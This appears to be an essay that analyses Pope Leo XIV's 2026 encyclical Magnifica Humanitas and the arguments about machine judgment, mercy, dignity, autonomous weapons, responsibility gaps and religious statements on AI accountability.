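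This criticism is slightly unfair to Leo, who said he would not treat AI comprehensively because authoritative work already existed, including within the Church. The 2025 note contains some of the missing philosophy. It divides human intelligence into an inward grasp of truth and step-by-step reasoning, and ties both to a living body with a history. It says AI is confined to a "logical-mathematical framework". But the note describes the connection between intelligence and the body more than it defends it, so a functionalist would still ask why a body is necessary.

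Critics outside the Church focused on Leo's certainty. Berg (2026), in *Will the Pope Owe an Apology to AI?*, pointed out that in the same encyclical Leo apologises for the centuries in which the Church tolerated slavery. Berg, who runs a nonprofit that studies AI cognition, thinks an institution with that history should be slower to declare who falls outside moral concern. His own experiments found that language models reported conscious experience far more often when he suppressed the parts of them associated with deception. The result is curious, but models learned to write such reports from human text and could produce them without having any experience. Berg himself calls the case for moral consideration of AI speculative.

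Kravcenko, in *§99 of Magnifica Humanitas and the Failure of Moral Imagination*, accuses Leo of inconsistency. Leo admits in paragraph 98 that nobody yet understands the internal workings of AI systems, but in paragraph 99 he says what those systems lack. Kravcenko also asks how AI could be an inert object if, as Leo says in paragraph 111, innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation. This second charge is weak, since Leo was speaking of technological innovation in general, and building a bridge could be a way of taking part in creation even though the bridge has no inner life. The first charge is better, because if nobody knows what happens inside these systems, Leo cannot have learned by inspecting them that they feel nothing, and his confidence has to come from a prior view about what minds are.

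Catholic commentators disagreed over what kind of claim he was making. In The Pillar's *Live updates* (2026), Charlie Camosy described one sentence in paragraph 99, that the power of AI is tied to data processing, as a technical claim rather than one about the nature of things. New research could overturn a technical claim. Joe Vukov replied with the Church's view of the nature of human intelligence, which laboratory results could not easily refute.

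Belief in souls does not settle the question either. Long (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, points to an argument by Brian Cutter, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, that if immaterial souls exist, people should give at least middling credence to the idea that future AI systems will have them. Cutter argues that it would be unreasonable to rule out souls in intelligent aliens made of unfamiliar material, and he thinks the main theories of the soul give no clear reason to treat machines differently. He also suggests that God gives souls to bodies that can use them, which rocks cannot. If the ability to use a soul depends on how a body works, a machine that worked enough like a human being would have it too. Cutter's argument weakens the first of Hochschild's three reasons, because a God who creates every soul directly could presumably create one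 for a machine.

### If nobody knows whether machines are conscious

This dispute does not apply to most of the systems that sort people today. None of these critics suggests that a credit score or a fraud model has an inner life, so premise 3 is unchallenged for such systems.

The argument from conscience is less secure when applied to advanced language models, but much of the criticism concerns moral status, while the argument is about agency. A dog feels joy and pain, and people can wrong it, but nobody would let it decide a benefits claim. Olah's findings could therefore be evidence of something important without refuting Leo's conclusion about judgment. To refute that conclusion, a critic would have to show that a machine can act for moral reasons and answer for the result.

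Uncertainty about agency also favours caution, at least when the decision is grave. A court would not keep a juror who might be asleep, even if nobody could prove it. Similarly, an army that doesn't know whether its software can make moral judgments has a reason not to let it choose whom to kill. This version of the argument requires no theology, but it supports only a ban that people would have to reconsider if the evidence changed.

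Leo means his objection to hold permanently. In paragraph 233, which Long quotes, he says that no computational system, "however sophisticated", can create a conscience that tells good from evil. The 2025 note was more guarded in one place, where it said that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. Anyone who thinks AI can never do so needs the religious or Aristotelian account of the mind, or a general argument like Searle's that computation can never amount to understanding.

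In either version, a right of appeal would not satisfy the argument, because many people never appeal and no person would have judged their cases. Taken at face value, the argument therefore supports a ban on letting machines make any decision that calls for moral judgment, which is more than Leo asks for. Refusing someone a job because of their character also seems to call for moral judgment, but in that case he asks mainly for accountability. He could resolve this mismatch by adding that when a decision is reversible, a person can supply the missing judgment later. That would also explain why he draws the line at irreversible decisions.

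### The argument from mercy

Leo's complaint that automated systems know nothing of mercy might run like this as an argument:

1. A just judge of a person must be able to forgive what the person has done and to hope that the person will change.
2. A system trained on past records can do neither, because it only projects the past forward.
3. So such a system cannot be a just judge of a person.

Premise 2 is partly wrong, because people change and their records can reflect it. If borrowers who defaulted in their twenties usually repaid their loans in their forties, a model could learn this and raise their scores with age. But that would be an estimate about borrowers in general, and a person can hope that someone will change even when it is unlikely. A magistrate may give a young offender another chance while expecting him to waste it. A bank could program something similar by approving every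 twentieth applicant below its cut-off, but this would not amount to forgiving those applicants, since they would have been approved by luck.

Leo links this to how people learn. He writes in paragraph 99 that human beings grow through "choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity", whereas a machine adapts statistically to data and feedback. He seems to imply that people who have needed forgiveness know what they are giving when they forgive others.

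Christians have a particular reason to accept premise 1, since they believe that God forgives and that nobody is beyond change. A secular reader may accept a weaker form, that people deserve second chances and that a decent society leaves room for them. Even then, the premise covers only some decisions. Reading a scan, for example, involves nothing to forgive. Forgiveness is also ordinarily up to the victim, and a loan officer cannot forgive a default on a debt to another bank. Officials can, however, decline to impose a penalty that the rules allow.

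Harsh judges are an obvious problem for premise 1. A judge who has never shown mercy still has the ability to, so she satisfies the premise, while software that always gave the minimum sentence would fail it. A defendant would sensibly choose the software. The judge's unused ability has some value, since the defendant can plead with her and she may relent next year. But it seems odd to call her more just than the software because of an ability she has never used.

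Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the United Nations expert on extrajudicial executions, gave a better answer in a 2013 report on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. He conceded that human soldiers, as a group, bring a "capacity for depravity" to war, but some of them also show grace and compassion. If designers calibrated machines never to fall below the legal minimum, the machines would never rise above it either, so an army of them would lose the best human conduct along with the worst. Whether that would be a bad result depends on how common each kind of conduct is, and civilians who expected a massacre would probably prefer machines that kept to the legal minimum.

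Biased judges are a bigger problem for the argument, because discretion also allows favouritism. Suppose clerks overlook a late form when the claimant reminds them of their own relatives, and enforce the deadline against everyone else. The pattern is unjust even though each exception is kind. Leo worries about prejudice in software, and a defender of mercy has to worry just as much about prejudice in who receives it.

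Lawmakers sometimes remove discretion for this reason. A state may pay a pension to everyone who reaches a certain age, whatever their character, and an examiner may mark papers without seeing the names. A clerk who applies such a rule cannot show mercy, but few people think that makes the rule unjust. If a lack of mercy did make a decision unjust, the decision would be unjust whether a clerk or a computer applied the rule.

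Leo offers the beginnings of a reply in paragraph 103, where he says that empathy "can, after all, be simulated" and that he means compassion, mercy and forgiveness as "real political actions". A parliament can act mercifully in that sense. It could order lenders to ignore any default more than six years old, and software might apply that order more reliably than bank staff would. But a parliament cannot foresee every case. If a claimant misses a deadline because she was in a coma, and the rule makes no exception for comas, somebody needs the power to depart from the rule.

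So the argument supports a duty to review machines' decisions more than a ban on delegating decisions to them, and the reviewer must be able to make exceptions. An appeal would not be enough if the official could only check that the software applied the rule correctly. Killing is different because mercy is possible only before the strike.

### The argument from dignity

The first two arguments concern what the machine lacks. The third concerns what happens to the person it judges:

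1. Every person has a worth that others must acknowledge when they decide to do that person grave harm.
2. Only someone who can recognise another as a person can acknowledge that worth.
3. A machine can only classify people by their data.
4. So a person whom a machine selects for grave harm suffers a wrong, even when the selection is correct.

Heyns stated the best-known secular version in the same United Nations report. He supposed that autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war and save lives on average, and asked whether it would still be "inherently wrong" to let them decide whom to kill. If it was, he wrote, no level of technical competence could justify their use. He reasoned that a human ought to make the decision to use lethal force and thereby take responsibility for each life lost. He cited a description of such weapons as treating people like vermin to be exterminated.

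Heyns meant this to protect enemy fighters as well as civilians. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, regard that as a strength. A campaign that objects only to civilian deaths may lose its case when targeting improves, and it implies that it is acceptable for machines to kill soldiers. Heyns's recommendations were more cautious than his reasoning. He asked states to adopt moratoria until they agreed on an international framework, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to deploy the weapons.

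By 2017 he had extended the argument in two ways, which Sharkey summarises. The target becomes an object to destroy and has no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. The people in whose name the weapon kills also lose some of their dignity, because they have given up the chance to make a moral decision.

### Objections to the dignity argument

Dieter Birnbacher, whom Sharkey treats as the argument's main critic, thinks that campaigners use the word "dignity" too loosely, sometimes for anything immoral and sometimes only to express revulsion. He ties dignity to a short list of individual rights, including the rights not to be severely humiliated and not to be used as a mere means. He therefore accepts that autonomous weapons could violate the dignity of civilians, who might live in constant dread of them. But remotely piloted drones can cause the same kind of dread. Birnbacher denies that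 a weapon demeans its victims just because a machine made the choice.

The Kantian form of the argument has a similar weakness. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), an article for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ariadna Pop discusses the claim that a machine programmed to kill treats a rational being as a mere object. If dignity consists in people's ability to direct their own lives, she argues, every weapon that kills them attacks it. Artillery shells and cruise missiles do not recognise anyone's humanity either. Heyns would have to say that the difference is that a human decides to fire the shell, and he did say that similar reasoning contributed to the ban on landmines, which kill whoever steps on them.

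Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, imagines a weapon that takes great risks with its own survival to avoid killing, and kills only to protect people. It would give more weight to human life than an exhausted soldier might. Haiden suspects that Heyns would still object, and concludes that the real complaint is that the weapon lacks consciousness and so cannot feel the weight of taking a life, even if it can calculate that life's value. He finds no proof that being killed by such a weapon must violate the victim's dignity. If he is right about the complaint, the dignity argument faces the same uncertainty about machine minds as the argument from conscience.

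Defenders of the objection to machine judgment answer that its critics misidentify what is wrong. Haiden quotes Renic and Schwarz, who wrote in 2023 that the problem lies in the moral character of the process that selects the target, whatever the effect on the person's body. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies to the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who had accused critics of autonomous weapons of idealising human soldiers. The paper argues that even if humans behave terribly, it still matters that a machine has no conception of the value of life or the horror of a violent death.

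Sparrow defends the argument in *Robots and respect*, though he also identifies what may be its most serious problem. He says the argument in its strongest form depends on regarding the robot itself as the killer. But Leo and the Vatican departments insist that machines are not agents and that human beings remain responsible for what they do with them. If the robot is only a tool, the commander does the killing, and the commander can recognise a person.

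Leo can avoid the contradiction by locating the wrong in what people do. Sharkey reports that a study for the Böll Foundation distinguishes the duty of those who kill to exercise considered judgment from the victim's right to appeal to someone's humanity. The duty does not require the robot to be an agent. A commander who sends out a weapon to find its own targets has arranged for people to die without anyone considering whether those particular people should. The commander has failed to respect the victims, whether or not they know it. On this reading, the argument supports a ban on delegating decisions to kill, because a review after the strike cannot supply the consideration that was missing before it. It also counts against some older practices, such as shelling an area without asking who is in it, which seems reasonable.

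### Does the same apply to a loan or a benefit?

Christians ground the first premise in the belief that God made human beings in his image, but the argument works with any account of equal human worth. In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas* (June 2026), Harcourt argued that no theology is necessary. Borrowing from the philosopher Cora Diamond, he pointed to ordinary habits that show how people matter to one another. People give each other names rather than numbers, treat the dead with solemnity, and do not regard human bodies as food. He thinks people had this attitude before they developed religious and philosophical theories to explain it. His account gives a secular reader a reason to dislike being a number in a database, though it does not show that every database wrongs the people in it.

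Heyns thought the principle went beyond killing. He wrote that most legal and moral codes assume that when a person faces death or "other grave consequences", humans should make the decision. Machines can make line calls in sport because those need only observation, but courts do not let them decide verdicts. He also noted that legal systems generally avoid trying people in their absence, which suggests that the accused should be able to face whoever decides their case.

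For civil decisions, Leo's own standard rules out only some ways of sorting people. In paragraph 104 he condemns systems that treat some lives as less worthy, or that exclude people without any chance of appeal. A lender that scores everyone by the same fair criteria and hears complaints would meet that standard. This is sensible, because offices sorted people by their data long before computers, and a clerk with a card index can also treat an applicant as a number.

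In these cases, the argument supports a right to a hearing, before the decision if the consequences are grave and soon afterwards if they are not. A hearing lets the claimant say something that is not in the file. A reviewer who looks only at the data the software has already processed may reach a better decision, but has not recognised the claimant as a person any more than the software did.

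## Who is responsible when an algorithm decides?

A claimant may get her money back after a hearing without learning whose fault the delay was. The clerk followed a flag, the software raised the flag because of a statistical pattern, and its developers had never heard of her. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a system causes harm for which no person can fairly bear responsibility. Such gaps would be a problem for Leo XIV, who wants someone to answer for every serious decision, because it may be unfair to make people answer for what they did not control.

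### How the gap arises

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias started from the common view that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternatives.

He argued that with ordinary machines, the instructions determine who has control. The manufacturer describes how a device will behave, and an operator who uses it as described takes over responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault because people don't expect candles to explode.

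Machines that learn make it harder to assign responsibility this way. One of Matthias's examples is a group of lifts in an office tower whose software adapts to the traffic by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer could not have predicted this failure, even if mathematicians could prove that the lifts would work well in the long run. Matthias did not think statistics help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best guarantees nothing about a particular lift.

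Matthias took a more serious case from medicine. Researchers had built a program to detect lung cancer cells in biopsy images, and had designed it to risk false alarms rather than miss a cancer. That was the right choice, even though a false alarm can cause a healthy patient great distress and expense. Having a pathologist check each result would be the obvious remedy, but Matthias replied that the program was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and that nobody would need it if every machine could have an expert beside it. His last point goes too far, since the program could still be useful as a second reader for a competent pathologist.

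Many current systems do not learn while in use. Engineers train a fraud model, test it and leave it unchanged until they retrain it, so they can know roughly how often it will be wrong but not which honest claimants it will flag. Matthias would say they cannot be responsible for those particular errors, while his critics think knowing the error rate is enough to make them responsible.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the software calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked whom a court could try instead:

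- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong people, and they designed it to make choices they could not predict. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery that may land off target. Sparrow thought that this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine whom it attacks.
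- The machine could be guilty only if people could punish it, and punishment requires suffering. No existing machine suffers in a way that would make people regret punishing it by mistake. A machine that did would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of sparing soldiers.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to be blamed themselves. He also held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, because enemies deserve at least that much respect and their relatives deserve to know who killed them and why. An army that used autonomous weapons would therefore wrong either the victims, by blaming nobody, or the commanding officer, by blaming him for something he did not control. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use them.

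### Can liability or rank close it?

Strict liability is a simple legal way to get victims paid. It makes a person or company pay for a harm even without being at fault, as the keeper of a dangerous animal must in many countries. Matthias himself observed that societies spread the cost of blameless accidents through insurance and taxation. Such a rule would compensate the executive and could compensate the claimant for her weeks without money. It would do less for the relatives of the dead soldiers, who want an explanation and perhaps a trial.

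Critics can also blame people for deciding to use the machine. Matthias conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers but called that "a different point", whereas for the critics it is the main one. An officer who releases a weapon that is known to attack surrendering soldiers has been reckless with their lives, and a court can judge that without working out what happened inside the weapon. If the army had tested the weapon thoroughly and it had never done such a thing, the deaths would look more like an accident. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen even in just wars. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, but a weapon that often fails makes its commander easier to blame. The responsibility gap is therefore probably confined to rare failures that careful people did not foresee.

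The comparison with child soldiers may even count against Sparrow. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under fifteen and using them to fight. The judges could convict him without deciding who was to blame for everything the children did. But the conviction did not cover each killing, so a victim's relative might still feel that nobody had answered for that death.

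Other critics would assign responsibility by military rank. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command can solve the problem because it already distributes responsibility. A general might answer for the rules of engagement, and a junior officer for sending the weapon to a particular village. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

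Someone who volunteers to take the blame for what a weapon does can hardly complain of unfairness, which deals with half of Sparrow's dilemma. But it is doubtful that volunteering can make anyone guilty. When a minister resigns over a scandal she knew nothing about, people may respect her for it without believing she did anything wrong. The main benefit of accepting blame in advance is probably that it gives the volunteer a strong reason to test the weapon first.

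### Is the chain of responsibility only a decree?

The Church calls for a chain of responsibility, from designer to user, that others can identify and verify. In their 2025 note, the Vatican departments accept much of what Matthias said about the technology. They acknowledge that AI systems sometimes follow paths that people cannot reconstruct, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a bad result. But they say that "full moral causality" belongs only to personal agents, so it is crucial to define which people are responsible.

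A machine's inability to bear responsibility does not mean that some person must bear it, since nobody is responsible for an earthquake. Matthias mentions a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, or anyone else. To show that a person is responsible, the Church also needs the premise that people who use a powerful system on others take on duties towards them. The Vatican departments come close to supplying this premise when they describe responsibility as care for others, which is "more than simply accounting for results achieved".

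With that premise, the chain gives people duties before anything goes wrong, as well as identifying who is to blame afterwards. In the benefits office, data scientists might have to test whether the model wrongly flags some groups more than others, a manager to justify the threshold, and the clerk to read the file. If a claimant wrongly loses her benefits, an investigator can find out who failed in their duty. The duties can also create control that did not exist before, because a manager who must justify a threshold has a reason to learn how it affects people.

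Leo XIV's wording of the demand also avoids most of Sparrow's complaint about unfairness. He wants the people who design, train, authorise and employ military AI to answer for "their decisions", which is narrower than making them answer for everything the machine does.

Software will sometimes harm someone even though everyone involved did their duty. The chain of responsibility then leads to no culprit, but Leo still wants a remedy for the harm, so somebody has to pay. The Church is then assigning liability by decree. That seems fair, because those who chose the system and benefit from it should bear the cost rather than the people it injured.

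A long chain can also divide responsibility so finely that nobody feels responsible. Leo warns researchers that if they look only at their own sector, they may unknowingly cooperate with harmful projects. He also says injustice comes from structures and mechanisms as well as individual choices, but he does not explain how a chain of individuals could answer for an unjust structure. One solution would be for a senior official to answer for the whole arrangement, including anything that nobody else's duties cover. The 2025 note seems to put more responsibility on people at the other end of the chain. It assigns ultimate responsibility to "the human decision-makers", and in a benefits office that could easily mean the clerk.

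### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had little real control over it can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. She compared the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew made errors that stalled the aircraft. Much of the press coverage focused on those errors. Elish emphasised that pilots who seldom fly by hand get out of practice, and that the automation had returned control to these pilots just when flying was hardest.

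Blame also fell on the nearest person after a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of drivers, but nobody faced charges for those failings.

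If a government department lets software stop payments by itself, and the software wrongly stops a thousand, ministers will have to explain why they trusted it. Suppose instead that a clerk must approve each stop, but has twelve seconds per file and never learns why the software flagged it. The clerk protects almost nobody, but the department can say that a trained official made every decision. An inquiry might then recommend more training for clerks and leave the threshold for flagging payments unchanged. In this respect a nominal check is worse than none, because it hides who made the important choices.

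It may also deprive the claimant of some of her legal rights, because a clerk's signature might seem to put her case outside the EU's protections against solely automated decisions. The SCHUFA judgment suggests that a signature alone should not defeat her claim, but she might need evidence of how the clerks work, and the department holds most of it.

Sparrow noticed a version of this problem in 2007, in research on software that would mark objects on a fighter pilot's screen as friend or foe. The pilot would make the final decision but might have no way of knowing if a marking was wrong. Sparrow thought it was still crucial to ask who was responsible for the information behind the human decision.

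Blame along the chain of responsibility should therefore be proportional to control. Whoever sets a reviewer's time, information and power to refuse should answer for reviews that fail for lack of them. Leo does not state this rule, though it would fit his demand that control over lethal force be "effective". A clerk who has an hour for each file and approves them all unread would still deserve a good part of the blame.

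### Should the law treat an AI system as a person?

Leo XIV rejected the idea of letting victims sue a machine when it is hard to find a person to blame. He told AI scientists at the Vatican in October 2026 that machines are tools, and that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. In the English text that Catholic Culture quotes, he said it could leave those who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity".

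The case for giving machines legal personhood is largely practical. A legal person can own property, make contracts and appear in court. Companies are legal persons even though people don't think they have feelings. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposed five criteria for the "purely legal responsibility" of machines, in the hope of avoiding disputes about whether a machine has a mind.

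Supporters of legal personhood for AI systems can argue that it would give victims a clear defendant. A patient misdiagnosed by a hospital's software would not have to find out whether the developer, the data supplier or the hospital was at fault. She would sue the system and collect from a fund attached to it. Her compensation would not depend on the system suffering, so legal personhood avoids Sparrow's claim that nobody can punish a machine. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, examines that claim.

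If developers and hospitals must pay as much into the fund as victims need, compulsory insurance would compensate victims equally well without making software a legal person. If they can pay a fixed sum and owe nothing more, the legal person protects them much as a shell company protects its owners. Leo's warning is most persuasive in this second case, because developers who can cap their losses have less reason to prevent harm.

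His phrase "faceless entity" is less persuasive because it also fits many companies, as OQ found when she dealt with SCHUFA. The Church does not object to companies as such, and the 2025 note asks regulators to ensure that "all legal entities" remain accountable for their use of AI. A court can at least summon a company's directors. An AI system could also have human directors, but victims could then sue them without the system having legal status.

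Leo also opposed giving machines rights. But if a machine could suffer, it would be wrong to deny it rights merely because they would complicate lawsuits. Sparrow thought that any machine fit for punishment would also have moral claims on people. Leo can dismiss the possibility of such claims only because he is sure that machines feel nothing, and as his critics complained, the encyclical does not argue for that.

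### Who chooses the values?

A company may formally accept responsibility and still be too powerful to hold to account. Matthias, who had described the responsibility gap nearly two decades earlier, told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

Leo's criticism of alignment is also about power. He argues in paragraph 107 of the encyclical that people must be able to discuss openly which ethical framework the machines follow. Otherwise, he warns, whoever runs the technology will build a private view of right and wrong into it as an "invisible infrastructure".

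Imagine that benefits offices in thirty countries use the same language model to summarise claims. Its developer tried to make it fair, but also trained it to point out when claimants change their stories. A conscientious clerk reads each summary and decides the claim, so there is always a human in the loop. Yet a few employees of one company have influenced how thirty welfare systems treat a claimant who was frightened and got her dates wrong. The clerk can't realistically notice this from a single file.

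Alignment researchers can answer that it hardly matters who chooses a system's values if engineers cannot make it follow any. Leo seems to agree, because he presents public discussion as a further condition and elsewhere encourages developers to instil good values. A harder objection is that the public might choose badly. A majority might want the model to be suspicious of foreigners, and the company might be right to refuse. Leo wants to test ethical frameworks against "shared standards of social justice", which would presumably protect the foreigners. But people disagree about social justice too, so the discussion would have to produce some of the standards by which he wants to judge it.

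In August 2026, Pope Leo XIV told Catholic legislators that "no single ideology or interest" should dictate the values in AI systems (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). This makes more sense as a demand about who takes part in choosing those values than as a literal requirement, which would be hard to satisfy because any set of values will suit some ideologies better than others.

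Leo finds a partial answer in subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made by the smallest community capable of making them. He objects to presenting people with decisions already made by others. For digital systems, he asks for independent checks, transparency about algorithms, equitable access to data and ways to seek redress. He also suggests managing data as a shared good, because many people contribute to it. In a benefits office, claimants' groups and front-line staff might debate the fraud threshold before the software goes live, and the local office might be able to change that threshold.

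Few towns, however, can audit a language model. Under subsidiarity, the more expertise a decision needs, the higher the level at which it is made, and many of the experts work for the companies whose power Leo wants to limit. He therefore relies on states and transnational bodies to guarantee fair rules. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that he regarded the lack of effective international institutions as the most urgent problem. Regulators with their own experts would help. So would a local right to refuse a system, since a town can decide that it does not want one even if it cannot audit it. In the Italian text of the October address, Leo XIV says that people have a responsibility to guide and change AI applications and, when necessary, to refuse them.

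### Human control in the service of domination

Putting humans in control does not make a system just. A secret police force could use software to list likely dissidents and have trained officers read every file, understand how the software works, overrule it when they disagree, and answer to their superiors for mistakes. These officers would have as much control as most critics of automation ask for, but dissidents would still go to prison.

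Obedient machines could make this kind of control tighter. A ruler who wants to arrest ten thousand people has always needed many police officers, clerks and guards, and some of them may refuse, delay or leak the list. If software did most of their work, a handful of people in firm control of it could give the orders and meet less resistance, and nobody would have control over those people.

Leo's remark about letting AI models establish "appropriate boundaries" suggests one safeguard, a model that refuses to compile the list. But if the developer sets those boundaries, the dissidents depend on the conscience of a company they did not choose. The company might also remove the boundaries when the government asks.

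In his August speech, Leo spoke of "a subtle form of domination when algorithms decide who is seen". That wording could mislead, because people own the algorithms and decide what they are for. He is clearer in the encyclical, where he says technical power does not automatically confer "the right to govern".

Moving control to a lower level would not remove the danger either, since a town council can mistreat a minority as badly as a ministry can. Leo anticipates this problem and says that subsidiarity without solidarity (the recognition that each person's future depends on everyone else's) ends up protecting particular interests. He expects the state to step in when the common good requires it. He also applies subsidiarity to the Church and asks for accountability and shared decisions there. Critics may think this overdue because the Church gives so much authority to one man.

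Leo's account of accountability better answers the example of the secret police. The officers answer for their decisions, but only to their superiors. Under paragraph 105, people would have to be able to challenge a listing and obtain a remedy, which a secret police force could hardly allow and remain secret. So human control protects people only if those who exercise it must answer to the people they decide about, before a court or another body they do not run.

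## Do other religious traditions make the same demand?

Protestant, Orthodox, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist leaders have also asked that people answer for what machines do. They agree less about whether a machine may ever make the decision. The sharpest disagreement is probably among Protestants. Some want armies to stop using AI to pick targets even if an officer approves every strike, while others accept AI in lethal action as long as a person oversees or reviews it.

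### The World Council of Churches

The World Council of Churches, a fellowship of mainly Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches that does not include the Catholic Church, took up autonomous weapons in November 2013, the same month as the Holy See. According to Mines Action Canada, the Council asked governments to support a pre-emptive ban on drones and other robotic weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention. Campaigners date the Holy See's own call for a ban to about six months later.

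In *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council* (2026), Jerry Pillay, general secretary of the World Council of Churches (WCC), explained what the WCC means by meaningful human control. People must be able to interrupt an autonomous system at any stage. Its operators must "fully comprehend" its capabilities, limits and possible consequences. Humans must remain accountable for any harm, whether as programmers, manufacturers, commanders, operators or governments. Pillay did not say how to divide the blame among them.

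A supervisor on the loop could satisfy the first condition, since a person can interrupt an attack without having approved it. But Pillay also said that autonomous systems should never have "ultimate authority" over life and death, and it is unclear who has that authority if the supervisor could stop every strike but never does. The condition about understanding is stricter. Taken literally, it would exclude any weapon that relies on a model whose workings nobody can explain, much as Leo XIV's objection to "opaque" processes would.

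Pillay's reasons overlap with the Catholic ones. He said that machines can never acquire moral reasoning or empathy, and that letting them make decisions that could kill or injure undermines people's God-given dignity. He gave more weight than Leo did to consequences such as accidental escalation. He also appealed to "Just Peace", an approach in which churches ask what would bring peace before they ask when a war is justified.

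In June 2026 the council went further than the Holy See. Independent Catholic News' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* reports that the council joined more than 100 organisations in asking companies and states to halt the use of AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The request covers even systems that only generate targets or advise commanders. Leo would apparently let an officer use a computer's target list if the officer really controlled the decision and could explain the list, whereas the signatories would not allow the list at all. Their position is consistent with Pillay's conditions if they think that no army currently meets those conditions.

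The council has paid less attention to civil decisions. The World Council of Churches' *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI* reports that its governing body asked in June 2023 for regulation and "accountability frameworks". In *WCC statement urges that technologies are placed at the service of people*, its executive committee warned that poor legislation could lead to miscarriages of justice by leaving courts unable to give victims adequate remedies. This warning resembles Leo's demand for redress, but Leo also names specific decisions, such as those about jobs and credit.

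### Evangelicals who accept AI in war

American evangelicals took a more permissive position in 2019, when more than 70 leaders signed *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. The initiative came from the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. *The Work of Our Hands*, a later ERLC guide for churches, reprints the statement and calls it the first faith-based statement on AI ethics. It may have been the first on AI in general, but by then religious groups had been issuing statements on autonomous weapons for more than five years.

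The signatories approved of using AI to "inform and aid" moral decisions, and noted that it often makes determinations as well as people do, or better. They denied that people can hand over their moral responsibility to any AI "that will ever be created", because God will judge only human beings, for their own actions and for those of the tools they make.

This differs from the Catholic argument from conscience. Leo objects that when a machine decides, nobody makes the moral judgment the case calls for, whereas the evangelicals object that people might use the machine as an excuse. On their reasoning, a commander who lets software choose a target is as guilty or innocent as if he had chosen it himself. That gives him a strong reason to be careful but doesn't forbid him to use the software.

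The signatories' article on war follows this reasoning. They wrote that AI may reduce deaths and better protect non-combatants, and that people bear "full moral responsibility" for whatever a deployed system does. They said any lethal action that AI conducts or substantially enables must involve human "oversight or review", which covers target lists as well as autonomous weapons. The "or" would allow an officer to review a strike only after it has happened. The signatories also wanted legitimate authorities to keep reviewing the data and decision-making processes behind military AI. This is a real safeguard, but it does not require a person to approve each strike beforehand.

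Christianity Today's *Google Employees Protest AI Weapons. Christians Might Too*, written in 2018, makes a similar case from just war theory, the Christian tradition that sets conditions for going to war and for fighting it. AI could make long-range missiles and drones more accurate and so spare innocent people. The theory also rules out weapons that nobody can control or contain, and the article gives the nuclear bomb as an example. The possible gain in accuracy is a serious religious reason to use more AI in war. If Christians must love their neighbours, including the family living beside a military target, they need a justification for refusing a more accurate weapon. But this argument supports better aim more than removing the human, since an officer can still decide when to fire an accurate missile.

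Evangelicals also have a reason to distrust human judges. The 2019 signatories wanted AI to help identify and eliminate the bias "inherent in human decision-making". Christians who believe that sin distorts everyone's judgment can hardly assume that a clerk will be fairer than a program. But the doctrine applies to programmers too. *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, a Southern Baptist Convention resolution from June 2023, states that the Fall has affected the development and use of these technologies along with the rest of creation.

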